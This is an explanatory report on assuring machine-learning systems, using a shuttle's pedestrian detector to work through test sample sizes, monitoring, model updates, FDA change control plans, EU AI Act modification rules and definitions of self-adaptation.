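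> 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

Since n is a whole number, the team needs 2,995 encounters. A handy approximation for small rates is three divided by the rate.

The team needs 2,995 encounters in rain to support the same limit for rain alone. Only 5% of the shuttle's encounters happen in rain, so the team would have to record about 59,900 encounters across the whole profile. At a hundred encounters a day, that would take about 20 months, and the company's claim covers only six months. Testing deliberately in rain would be much quicker, but the test rain would have to resemble the town's.

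The company's own claim, a miss rate of at most 2% in darkness, takes far less testing to support. The detector would need to get through 149 encounters in darkness without a miss. But its true miss rate in darkness is 1%, so it would pass that test only about 22% of the time, even though the claim is true. The company would do better to plan a larger test that allows some misses. With 1,000 encounters, up to 12 misses would still support the claim at 95% confidence, and this detector would pass about four times in five. The company has to fix the number of encounters and the number of allowed misses before the test, because the 95% no longer holds if it keeps testing until the count looks good.

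For rare accidents, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. University of York guidance on testing automated driving starts from German crash statistics, which give an average of 3.85 million km between collisions. To show with 95% confidence that it matches that average, a car would have to drive 11.6 million km without a collision. The count would restart after every change to the driving function or its environment.

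Some systems must be so reliable that testing them in operation can't provide enough confidence in any feasible time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues say researchers identified this problem almost thirty years before their paper. Combining the tests with other evidence may raise the reliability that a team can support. The rest of the assurance case then matters more, but the other evidence needs justifying too.

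### What can invalidate the count

The figure of 2,995 holds only if the encounters are independent. Camera frames are far from independent, and encounters may not be independent either. Suppose 3,000 encounters come from 300 regular passengers, each met ten times. If the detector always gives the same result for the same person in the same coat, the test contains only 300 independent trials. A test with no misses would then support a miss rate under about 1%, ten times the claimed limit. Testers can reduce the problem by spreading the encounters over many people, streets and weeks.

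The sample also has to represent actual use. If the 2,995 encounters were drawn like the fine-weather test set, only about 30 would be in heavy rain. Even if the detector missed nobody in those 30, they would only support a claim that its miss rate in rain is under about 9.5%. A random sample of the same size from the real profile would contain about 150 rain encounters and, again with no misses, would lower that bound to 2%. A sample that testers draw fairly in summer will no longer be representative by December.

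The labels can also be wrong, because the people who review the recordings may struggle to see the same pedestrians the detector tends to miss, such as someone in dark clothes on an unlit street. If they overlook half of the people the detector misses, the measured miss rate falls from 0.43% to about 0.22%. A run of 2,995 encounters with no recorded misses would then support a limit no lower than about 0.2%.

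Labels can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors when scored against the labels from discussion.

Finally, the model in use must be the one that the team tested. Because the computer on board may store numbers less precisely than the one used for testing, Paterson and colleagues ask engineers to repeat the verification after installation. An update from the supplier raises the same problem. Earlier results may still be useful evidence if the team can show that the update can't have made the detector worse, but adding the old count to the new one without showing this assumes what the test should establish.

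### An average or a minimum

A limit on the average lets a team compensate for bad results in one condition with good results in another. If the shuttle's developers eliminated every miss in daylight, the rain miss rate could rise from 4% to 5.6% without changing the overall rate of 0.43%, even though people walking in the rain would be at greater risk.

The shuttle company or its insurer needs the average to predict the total number of misses in a year. The average is also the right figure for comparing two detectors on the same route, if every miss does the same harm. A minimum standard for every condition is more useful to people who can't choose when they travel, such as night-shift workers, and to a regulator who wants to protect them. Developers also need a figure for each condition, because the average doesn't show them what to fix.

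The minimum standard also lets the company promise an overall miss rate without knowing next winter's weather. If the detector misses no more than 0.5% of people in any condition, it misses no more than 0.5% overall, whatever the mix of those conditions. With only a limit on the average, the company would need to know the weather to make the same promise.

The drawback is the amount of evidence needed. If the tests are independent, three separate limits, each with 95% confidence, all hold with only about 86% confidence. To be 95% confident in all three at 0.1%, the company would need about 4,093 clean encounters in each condition instead of 2,995. Three conditions is also very few. The stop-sign example has 1,728 combinations, and even 2,995 clean trials for each would come to about 5.2 million.

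AMLAS leans towards the minimum, since the model has to maintain its score across the whole range of conditions, but in practice a team will have to group conditions and argue that each group is uniform enough. The minimum doesn't always determine which model to use. Hawkins and colleagues imagine five candidates that all exceed the minimum accuracy for every class of object, each performing best on a different class. The best choice may differ between town and country, so it depends on the operational profile. For the shuttle, it seems sensible to set a minimum for each condition that the company can afford to test, then use the average to choose between the detectors that pass.

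### When test results and use disagree

A model's accuracy in use can be far below its test score. Epic, a US company that supplies hospital record software, sells a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked its scores against what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

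Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model identified 843 of these and missed 1,709, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, so only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The developer's figures didn't hold at this hospital, but the comparison can't show why. Possible reasons include different patients and different ways of deciding who had sepsis and when it began.

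Use can also reveal problems that an accuracy score would not show. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, which is in clinical trials and clinical use. After deployment, its assurance team had to revisit the original hazard analysis because new hazards had emerged. In one of them, the system correctly classifies a sample as cancerous but marks too little of the tissue on its map. This would count as a correct classification, but a doctor who relied on the map could underestimate the cancer. Paterson and colleagues do not report how often this happens, so the case is stronger evidence of a gap in the measure than of a fall in accuracy.

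### Monitoring when the true answers are missing

AMLAS divides monitoring into online and offline. Online monitoring checks the model against its requirements while it runs, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if the model doesn't meet them. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that make those requirements outdated, such as the new hazard in the prostate system.

Accuracy is hard to monitor online because the correct answer is often missing or late. The shuttle can't tell that its detector has missed somebody unless it has another way of knowing that the person was there. In medicine, the answer may arrive months later, so the accuracy figure describes the model as it was months ago. Sometimes the answer arrives only for certain patients. If only people with a positive result have a biopsy, the hospital learns how many positive results were false, but it learns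 of a missed cancer only when the patient falls ill.

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of recordings, including stretches where the detector reported nobody, but this works slowly. Suppose the company checks 1,000 encounters a month. It should find about four misses with the usual mix and about eight in winter. If it sets the alarm at nine or more misses, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal months and detect the higher rate in only about 35% of winter months. With 10,000 encounters, the expected numbers would be 43 and 76, which are easy to tell apart.

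Monitoring the conditions takes less work than labelling new data. Engineers call a change over time in a model's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answers, "drift". A weather log and a clock are enough to show that the shuttle's mix has moved from 80/15/5 to 60/30/10, and the sum then gives a predicted miss rate of 0.76% without new labels. This assumes that the miss rate within each condition is unchanged. If a scratched lens raised the daylight rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the overall rate would reach 0.75%, almost the same as in winter, but the prediction based on the weather log would still be 0.43%.

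A second sensor can help reveal what the camera misses through its scratched lens. If a laser scanner registers a person-sized object where the camera's detector reports nothing, the shuttle can save the recording for someone to check. The number of these disagreements isn't a miss rate, because the scanner also makes mistakes and may fail in the same downpour as the camera.

Another approach is to estimate the unseen answer statistically. Asaadi, Denney and Pai tried this in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), using a flight simulator and an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates the distance from the centreline, and the requirement is that the true distance stays under 2 metres. Nobody observes the true distance in operation, so the researchers built a second model from simulator data, where they knew it. At each moment, this model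 combines the camera image, the network's recent estimates and the aircraft's likely previous position to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within the limit. It also uses the result of a check for unusual images, because an image unlike the earlier data is poor evidence of where the aircraft is.

Asaadi and colleagues designed the output to support decisions during a journey, such as whether to take precautions when confidence drops. For the shuttle, a similar model might estimate the chance that somebody is in the road when the detector reports nobody. This second model also needs evidence. Asaadi and colleagues built theirs with data from the same simulated environments they used for the network, so both could be wrong in the same new situation.

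The choice of alarm level also needs care. Their model sorts the true distance into nine bands, seven of them within the 2-metre limit, and should give every band the same probability when the inputs are unfamiliar. It would then give a 78% probability that the aircraft is within the limit, even with no useful information about the distance, so an alarm that sounds below 70% might never go off.

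## Adaptability as the ease of changing a deployed model

Monitoring only helps if somebody can act on its results. If the shuttle company learns that its detector misses too many people in heavy rain, it can keep the shuttle off the road in that weather or have the supplier change the detector. One meaning of "adaptability" is how easily people can change a deployed model in this way. Some frameworks use the word for a different property, which concerns changes that a system makes to itself in use.

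Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, use the word for changes that people make. They list three properties a learned model should have once engineers have built it into a system:

- "Fit-for-purpose" means that the model suits its intended job in that particular system.
- "Tolerated" means that the rest of the system can cope when the model is occasionally wrong. Ashmore and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a learned model to be as reliable as ordinary hardware or software.
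- "Adaptable" means that people can easily change the model after deployment.

To tolerate a wrong output, a system has to detect it and replace it with something else, such as a fixed safe value, the model's last good output, or the answer of a simpler program. These arrangements depend on what the model's errors look like, so a change to the model can stop them from working. The shuttle's braking software might cope with one missed frame but not with ten in a row. A new detector could miss fewer frames overall but more of them in a row.

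Ashmore and colleagues tie adaptability to updating, their term for managing and carrying out changes to the model. They suggest that learned models may change faster than ordinary software, because systems in use can collect the data for training the next version. The simplest precaution is to install an update only while the system is in a safe state. A self-driving car, for example, could be updated while it is parked with the brake on, the doors locked and nobody inside. A system that can't stop can run two identical channels and update one while the other works. In either case, the software should reject a corrupted or half-loaded file, check that the new model is compatible with the rest of the system, and prevent anyone from starting an update by accident.

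These precautions make the switch safe, but they don't show that the new version is good enough to install. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues found that methods for updating models were scarce and typically couldn't provide the assurance that safety-critical systems need.

### Modifiability, adaptability and maintainability

Adaptability, as Ashmore and colleagues define it, is close to modifiability in the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, ISO/IEC's general model of software quality. A product is modifiable if people can change it effectively and efficiently "without introducing defects or degrading existing product quality". ISO/IEC describes this as a combination of changeability and stability, whereas Ashmore and colleagues' definition includes only changeability. If an engineer can overwrite the shuttle's detector from a laptop in ten minutes, the detector is adaptable in their sense, even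 if the new version works badly.

ISO/IEC 25010 also has a property called adaptability, but defines it as how effectively and efficiently people can adapt a product for different hardware, software or conditions of use, or transfer it to them. This covers fitting the detector to a cheaper computer or to a town with snow, but not retraining it to do better on the same streets, which is a matter of modifiability. A supplier could therefore sell a detector as "adaptable" because it runs on any computer, even if it is very hard to improve.

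*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a French white paper by engineers from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, uses a third term, maintainability. It defines this as the ability to extend or improve a system while it continues to comply with the requirements that haven't changed. This differs from ISO/IEC's modifiability when a system performs better than required. Suppose the detector's miss rate in darkness must not exceed 2%, and an update halves its misses in rain but raises its miss rate in darkness from 1% to 1.2%. The update doesn't meet ISO/IEC's definition, because it degrades existing quality, but it meets the white paper's because the detector still satisfies the requirement.

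The white paper's version seems more practical for learned models, since almost any retraining will make a model slightly worse at something. But it protects only performance covered by a written requirement. If the company never set a requirement for detecting people in wheelchairs, an update could make the detector much worse at finding them and still comply.

A neural network is easier to change than to keep stable when changed. ISO/IEC notes that modifiability depends partly on modularity, the ability to change one component without affecting others. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often edit the rule for rain without changing the rule for darkness. But training a neural network on more pictures of rain adjusts parameters that it also uses to interpret dark streets.

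### What a change costs

The January 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 25023, which supplies measures for the qualities in ISO/IEC 25010, includes two measures of modifiability. One compares the time a change took with the expected time. The other is the share of changes that the team completed on schedule without causing an incident. Both are useful, but they measure each change as a whole, and for a learned model it helps to know which part of the change is slow.

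The table splits an update into seven steps. The entries marked "proposal" are suggestions that do not come from a standard.

| Step | What to measure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the need | Time from the start of the problem to the decision to act | Proposal |
| Collecting data | Days needed to record and label enough examples of the problem | Proposal |
| Retraining | Actual time divided by expected time | Draft ISO/IEC 25023, applied to one step |
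| Testing | Misses by the new version, in each condition, of people the old version found | Proposal |
| Re-arguing the assurance case | Share of claims that need new evidence or a new argument | Proposal |
| Release | Share of updates completed on schedule without an incident | Draft ISO/IEC 25023 |
| Rollback | Time needed to restore the old version, measured in a drill | Proposal |

For the shuttle, retraining may be the quickest step. It might take one night, but at a hundred encounters a day, the company needs 100 days to record 10,000 fresh encounters for testing, which is more than half of the six months its claim covers. Only about five of each day's encounters are in heavy rain, so collecting 500 examples of rain for training would take another 100 days. If a supplier advertises overnight retraining, the company still knows very little about when it can have a better detector.

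Some of the draft's testing measures, such as code coverage (the share of a program's code that the tests run), don't carry over well to learned models. Ashmore and colleagues point out that a neural network typically does about the same amount of computation for every input. Testing it on a single photograph may therefore run nearly all of its code and give coverage close to 100%, even though the test shows almost nothing.

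The team can re-argue the case more quickly if it has recorded which version of the model each piece of evidence came from. An update to the detector affects every test result from the old version, but not the evidence that the brakes work or the argument that a 2% miss rate is acceptable on this route.

The company also has to prepare for rollback by keeping the old detector and a version of the surrounding software that works with it. If an update changed the braking software too, restoring only the old detector creates a combination that nobody has tested.

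### A better total with fifteen new misses

Suppose the supplier retrains the shuttle's detector with more images of heavy rain, and the company runs both versions on recordings of the same 10,000 encounters. The old detector misses 43 people and the new one misses 35. Twenty people are missed by both. The new detector therefore finds 23 people whom the old one missed, but it also misses 15 whom the old one found. The figures for each condition might look like this:

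| Condition | Encounters | Missed by old detector | Of these, found by new | New misses | Missed by new detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 8,000 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Darkness | 1,500 | 15 | 4 | 13 | 24 |
| Heavy rain | 500 | 20 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **43** | **23** | **15** | **35** |

The overall improvement could be luck. The two detectors gave different results for 38 people, and if they were equally good, the new one would do at least this well on those 38 about 13% of the time. The changes within conditions are more striking, as the new detector is much better in heavy rain and seems to be worse in darkness.

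The company claims, with 95% confidence, that the detector's miss rate in darkness is at most 2%. With 15 misses in 1,500 encounters, the company can be 95% confident that the old detector's rate is below about 1.5%. With 24 misses, it can only be confident that the new detector's rate is below about 2.2%. The new detector missed 1.6% of people in this test, so its true rate may still be within 2%, but the company no longer has the evidence to claim this, even though the total improved.

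Some of the old evidence could carry over if the new detector rarely missed people the old one would have found. Its miss rate can't be higher than the old rate plus the rate of these new misses. If there had been no new misses in the 1,500 dark encounters, the company could add about 0.2 percentage points to the old limit and claim a limit of about 1.7%. Its confidence would fall to 90%, because it would be relying on two estimates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. With 13 new misses, the same method gives a limit of about 2.9%, which is worse than ignoring the old results.

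The update can also invalidate arguments that don't depend on the 2%. The old detector missed 4% of people in heavy rain and 1% in darkness, so a remote operator was right to pay more attention in heavy rain. The new detector misses 1% in heavy rain and 1.6% in darkness, so the operator should now pay more attention in darkness. If the company had already stopped running the shuttle in heavy rain, the update would be a mistake, because misses in the other 9,500 encounters rise from 23 to 30.

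A summary score can hide all this. The draft of ISO/IEC 25023 scores the replacement of one product with another by the share of relevant quality measures on which the new product is at least as good as the old. If the company uses the overall miss rate and the miss rate in each condition, the new detector scores three out of four, but the score doesn't show that the measure on which it does worse is the one in the company's claim.

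Comparing two versions takes fairly little work, because encounters in which both detectors find the person, or both miss them, don't affect the difference between the totals. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the 38 encounters where the detectors disagree, plus any false alarms.

As with any verification data, the developers must not have trained on these recordings. Training on them is tempting because the 43 misses are the best available examples of what the old detector got wrong. If the developers have done so, the company needs a new test set.

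### Agreeing on changes in advance

Manufacturers would rarely retrain a model if every new version needed approval, but with no further approvals, the original one would soon describe a product that nobody used any more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this by letting medical device manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

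The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of the modifications the manufacturer intends to make.
- A modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them. According to National Law Review, this covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
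- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that some modifications still require a new application, such as those that fall outside the plan or fail its criteria. Healthcare Dive reports that all changes must also stay within the device's intended use, and that the FDA has authorised plans for devices on all three of its main routes to market.

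A plan has to be fairly narrow. The FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications and describing them specifically, according to FDA Law Blog (2025) on the December 2024 version. A plan to "retrain whenever this improves accuracy" would probably be too vague.

The shuttle isn't a medical device, but its company could write a similar plan. The description might allow retraining on new images from the same camera and streets. The protocol might require a test on at least 1,500 dark encounters that the developers have never seen, with enough evidence to support the 2% limit. The impact assessment would cover the risk that a change improves detection in rain but worsens it in the dark. The detector with 35 misses would fail this protocol despite its better total, so the company could not release it under the plan.

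The plan is valuable because someone who writes the test before seeing the results can't later choose the overall miss rate just because it looks good.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also allows planned changes. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification", and requires a new assessment, if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn in use is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation.

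Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, uses invented cases to show how hard it is to tell whether a change is a substantial modification. In one, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

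He finds smaller changes to the same software less clear:

- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided. The risks may change although the code and training data have not.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version, and the accuracy of its predictions changes significantly.

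Whether a change requires a new assessment depends heavily on what the first one covered. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that foresees many changes can avoid reassessments later. This freedom could be a weakness, because providers of recruitment software normally carry out the assessment themselves, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before anyone relies on it. The European Commission's guidelines on substantial modification, which might limit how much a provider can cover in advance, were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

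The Act also affects who makes a change. Anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become the provider of the modified system and take on a provider's duties. If the high-risk rules applied to the shuttle, its company would therefore have a good reason to leave retraining to the supplier.

Both the FDA's plans and the AI Act's test apply to one product at a time, so they can miss harm to other products that depend on it. In another of Schnurr's invented cases, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second system, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to adjust how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its software on newer data, as its plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. But a score of "high risk" now describes a different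 group of patients, so the ward system may receive inputs outside the range its vendor tested. Its alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed it, and probably neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

### When change is too easy

One objection to treating ease of change as a virtue is that it makes bad changes easier too. A quick way to install a new detector can also be used to install an untested one, or one that an attacker has altered. Ashmore and colleagues want protection against corrupted updates to account for deliberate attempts to bypass it.

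Easy retraining also gives a supplier more chances to pass a test by luck. Suppose the supplier submits a new version every month, and the company tests each one on fresh recordings. Each test at 95% confidence can pass a version that breaks the limit up to one time in twenty. If all twelve versions in a year broke the limit, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 46%.

The company can allow for this by making each test stricter. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, each test may have only about a 1 in 240 chance of passing a bad version. For the 2% limit in darkness, with no misses allowed, this raises the required number of encounters from 149 to 272. The extra testing is feasible, but the company has to know how many versions will be tested, including any that the supplier tests on the same recordings and drops without reporting.

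Another reply is that a bad update does little harm if the company can reverse it quickly, but the company must first notice the harm. Ashmore and colleagues mention releasing an update gradually across a fleet so that the manufacturer can measure its effects, with due regard for the ethics of doing so. A single shuttle meets about 105 people in darkness each week, and on the test figures the new detector would miss about 0.6 more of them than the old one. The company could therefore wait a long time for a clear warning, even if it checked every recording. With a hundred shuttles it would get one much sooner, but only by exposing many more people to the worse detector.

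ISO/IEC's definition of modifiability avoids part of the objection, because a change that introduces defects doesn't count towards it. This suggests that a team should measure the time from discovering a problem to releasing a version supported by enough evidence. Installing files faster then barely shortens that time unless testing also gets faster. The rules for planned changes encourage the same approach, since they reduce the paperwork for an update without removing the tests. But they rely on the manufacturer to follow its own plan, and FDA Law Blog raises the question of whether the FDA would reject a plan from a company that had broken the rules on controlling design changes.

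Making models hard to change would not solve the problem either, because known faults would stay in use for longer. If the company needs to act at once, it can keep the shuttle in the depot during heavy rain while the team spends the 100 days it needs testing a replacement. Passengers would have no service at those times.

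## Adaptability as the system's own ability to change

Several frameworks use "adaptability", or a similar term such as "adaptiveness", to mean a system's ability to change its own behaviour in use. If the shuttle's detector could adjust itself to heavy rain, for example, passengers wouldn't have to wait for engineers to test a replacement. A system can have this ability without being easy for people to modify, and vice versa. A detector that learns on every trip may be very hard for anyone to correct.

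### How frameworks define self-adaptation

In its quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC calls this property functional adaptability and defines it as the degree to which a system can learn accurately from data, or from the results of its own earlier actions, and use what it has learned in later predictions. Taken literally, this definition covers almost every learned model, even a detector that engineers trained once and never changed, because training is a way of learning from data. Later in the standard, ISO/IEC gives a narrower explanation, which describes a system that adapts itself to the changing environment it works in.

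The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and recital 12 ties this to self-learning capabilities that let the system's behaviour change while it is in use. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat adaptiveness as optional because of the word "may", so a model that stays fixed after deployment can still be an AI system under the Act.

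One passage in the European Commission's guidelines is hard to reconcile with this reading. The Commission places some simple systems outside the Act because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". If "adjust" meant changing after deployment, that optional feature would become a requirement. It probably means only that a system gives different outputs for different inputs, but this is unclear from the guidelines.

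*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of researchers, takes its definition from LENS, a framework for evaluating autonomous systems. Adaptability in LENS is a system's ability to adapt itself to different work scenarios, environments and conditions, over long or short periods. It has two parts:

- The adaptation trigger is whatever sets off the change.
- The adaptation object is what changes, such as parameters, components, modes or tasks, and how it changes.

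If the shuttle slows down whenever its wipers speed up, the trigger is the wiper speed and the object is the driving mode. Separating the two helps assurance because an assessor can test each one. The wipers may fail to speed up in heavy rain, or the slower mode may still be too fast.

### Switching models and reinforcing errors

ISO/IEC also counts a system as functionally adaptive if it switches between classification models in response to events in its environment, even if it doesn't learn continuously. Suppose the shuttle gets a second detector for use in darkness, where it misses 0.5% of people instead of the first detector's 1%, and a light sensor switches between the two. The system then changes with the light level, even though both detectors stay the same.

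In 10,000 encounters, 1,500 of them in darkness, the night detector should prevent seven or eight misses. But the sensor can also select it by mistake in daylight, perhaps under trees. If this happens in 2% of the 8,000 daylight encounters, and the night detector misses 5% of people in daylight, the mistake adds about eight misses and cancels the gain. Testing the two detectors separately would not reveal this.

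ISO/IEC also warns that more functional adaptability is generally, but not always, better. A system that gives extra weight to an uncertain decision because it made the same decision before can become more likely to cause harm.

The shuttle's detector would run this risk if it trained on its own answers. Suppose 50 of the 1,500 people it meets in darkness wear dark coats, and they account for 12 of its 15 misses there. The detector would then learn from 38 dark-coated people labelled "pedestrian" and 12 labelled "empty road". After the update it might miss more of them, which would put more wrong labels into the next round of training. A detector that learned faster would get worse sooner. Comparing its answers with its own labels would show hardly any errors.

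Article 15 of the AI Act addresses this danger. Makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. The Act's definition of an AI system does not require adaptiveness, but the Act places extra duties on makers of adaptive systems.

### Working well without changing

Another sense of adaptability does not require the system to change. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, define it as the ability "to work well in different but related contexts". They separately define flexibility as the ability to react to changing demands or conditions, and retrainability as the ability to run the training process again on new data. In their terms, a detector that switches models at dusk is flexible.

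Their sense of adaptability is close to generalisation, which is how well a model does on examples it did not see in training. In the narrow sense of generalisation, the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. The shuttle's detector generalises well in this sense if it misses only 0.1% of people in new daylight recordings from its own town. If it then misses 0.5% in the next town, which has the same weather but cobbled streets and more cyclists, it generalises well but adapts poorly. People also use "generalisation" loosely for success in new settings, which is hard to separate from adaptability.

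*Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2022) treats generalisation as a form of adaptation that learned systems have from the start. A network can respond sensibly to new conditions without an engineer adjusting its parameters for them. For assurance, though, it seems better to distinguish generalisation from adaptation. If a model works in a new town without changing, its earlier test results still describe it, even if they don't cover the new streets.

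Kriuk (2026), in the self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, separates three abilities: handling many tasks, adapting to a new task without a person redesigning or retuning the system, and changing one's own structure. He thinks, though he hasn't measured it, that making models larger has brought great success with the first, partial success with the second and almost none with the third. He also points out that people still do much of the adapting when they choose a prompt or decide which documents a model should retrieve.

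### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions of self-adaptation to four systems. The last column uses a stricter test from Ritz and colleagues, who call a system self-adaptive only if, without human help, it replaces one of its components, changes how its components fit together, or moves them to another location, such as a different computer.

| System | Functional adaptability | AI Act adaptiveness | Trigger and object | Change of component or structure |
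|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model that engineers retrain every month | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Detector that switches to a night model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model that updates its weights online | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Language-model agent with fixed weights that keeps notes between tasks | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |

The definitions agree most closely about a model that engineers retrain. The only doubt is that ISO/IEC mentions learning from new training data without specifying who supplies it. The classification changes if a program decides when to retrain, trains the model and installs the result. Ritz and colleagues count retraining as self-adaptation once the whole process is automatic. Under that definition, a company could make its system self-adaptive just by removing human approval of each new version.

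Unlike the other definitions, the AI Act's does not count the switch to the night model as adaptation, because the detector learns nothing when it switches. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021), based partly on interviews with people in industry, offers a way to avoid this disagreement by recording whether a system's adaptation is rule-based or self-evolving. The night switch is rule-based, and the AI Act covers only self-evolving adaptation.

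In online learning, a model updates its weights from the data it receives in use. This is the clearest case of adaptation under most definitions, but not under that of Ritz and colleagues, who distinguish changes to parameters from changes to components. Adjusting the weights in place seems to be a change to parameters, while training a copy overnight and swapping it in counts as replacing a component, even if the new weights are identical.

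The agent that keeps notes is the hardest to classify. Suppose a support chatbot writes down what it learned after each conversation and reads its notes before the next. It fits the definition of functional adaptability well because it uses the results of earlier actions. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) would also include the chatbot, because it lists accumulating knowledge as a form of adaptation alongside parameter updates. But notes don't fit neatly into the LENS list of adaptation objects, because they aren't clearly parameters, components, modes or tasks.

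Under the AI Act, whether the chatbot counts as adaptive may depend on where the system ends. According to the European Commission, an adapted system may produce different results from the previous one for the same inputs. If a customer asks the same question in March and June and gets different answers, the chatbot seems to have adapted. The language model inside it stayed the same but received different inputs each time, since the notes were part of the text it read. It makes more sense to judge the whole chatbot, because that is what the customer deals with.

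These descriptions don't establish whether a system works well in different but related contexts, which only tests in those contexts can show. A model that updates itself every hour could perform worse in a new town than one that is never updated.

### Evidence about a system that has since changed

A test result describes the version tested. Suppose the shuttle's detector updates its weights every night. The shuttle meets about 15 people in darkness each day, so each version has only about 15 such encounters before the next update. Even if a version misses nobody, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate in darkness is below about 18%, while the company claims a rate of at most 2%.

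Ten days without a miss would provide 150 encounters, enough to support a limit of 2% on the miss rate. But that limit applies to the average of ten versions, so the version now on the road could miss nearly 20% of people if the other nine missed none.

Notes can likewise make the system in use differ from the one that was tested. If the company tests its chatbot with no notes, it hasn't tested the chatbot that customers will use a month later. After one mistaken refund, the chatbot might write down that refunds of £140 need no approval, and it could then repeat the mistake in every later conversation. But notes are easier to correct than weights, because people can read them and delete the bad ones. Clearing them all restores the system that the company tested.

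Continual learning is learning from a sequence of tasks or changing data without starting afresh. Its best-known problem is forgetting, where a system that keeps learning can get worse at what it already did well. Over a summer of long days, for example, the shuttle's detector might adjust its weights to daylight so much that it misses more people when the dark evenings return.

The ability to learn can decline too. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. The networks were getting worse at learning new tasks, not forgetting old ones. Continually resetting a few little-used units preserved the networks' ability to learn.

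The experiment used a sequence of artificial tasks, so it can't show how quickly a shuttle's detector would decline. But it does suggest that a supplier's demonstration of good adaptation in the first month is little evidence of how well the system will adapt in the third year.

### Limiting and checking the changes

The simplest response is to limit what the system may change. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) describes two kinds of requirement that engineers can set before use. "Awareness requirements" define thresholds below which a system must adapt, and "evolution requirements" limit which changes it may choose. *Requirements and Assessment of Languages and Frameworks for Adaptation Models* (2018) adds conditions for each possible change, because not every change is feasible in every situation.

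A rule might let the shuttle switch to one of three tested detectors when the laser scanner detects too many people that the camera missed, but only while the shuttle is parked. Every version the shuttle can switch to then has its own evidence, but switching can't solve a problem that none of the three detectors can handle.

A limit can also cover the kind of change. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) sorts adaptations into levels. Tuning and retraining are at one level, rewriting a program routine is one level higher, and redesigning the interfaces between parts is the next level up. A system's "adaptive range" is the set of levels at which it can adapt without human intervention. An assurance case could state this range as an assumption. If the chatbot is allowed to write notes but starts writing programs for itself, it has gone beyond the range the case covers.

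The company could also check each update before it takes effect, but collecting enough data is difficult with a single shuttle. If the company checks an update every night for a year and wants at most a 5% chance of passing any version that breaks the 2% limit, each check needs 440 encounters in darkness without a miss. The shuttle takes 29 days to meet that many people.

Monthly updates would leave enough time to collect the encounters for each check, but the detector would adapt much more slowly. The company could instead use stored recordings for the checks, if the detector never trains on them. However, these recordings will gradually stop resembling the streets, and the detector is meant to adapt because the streets change.

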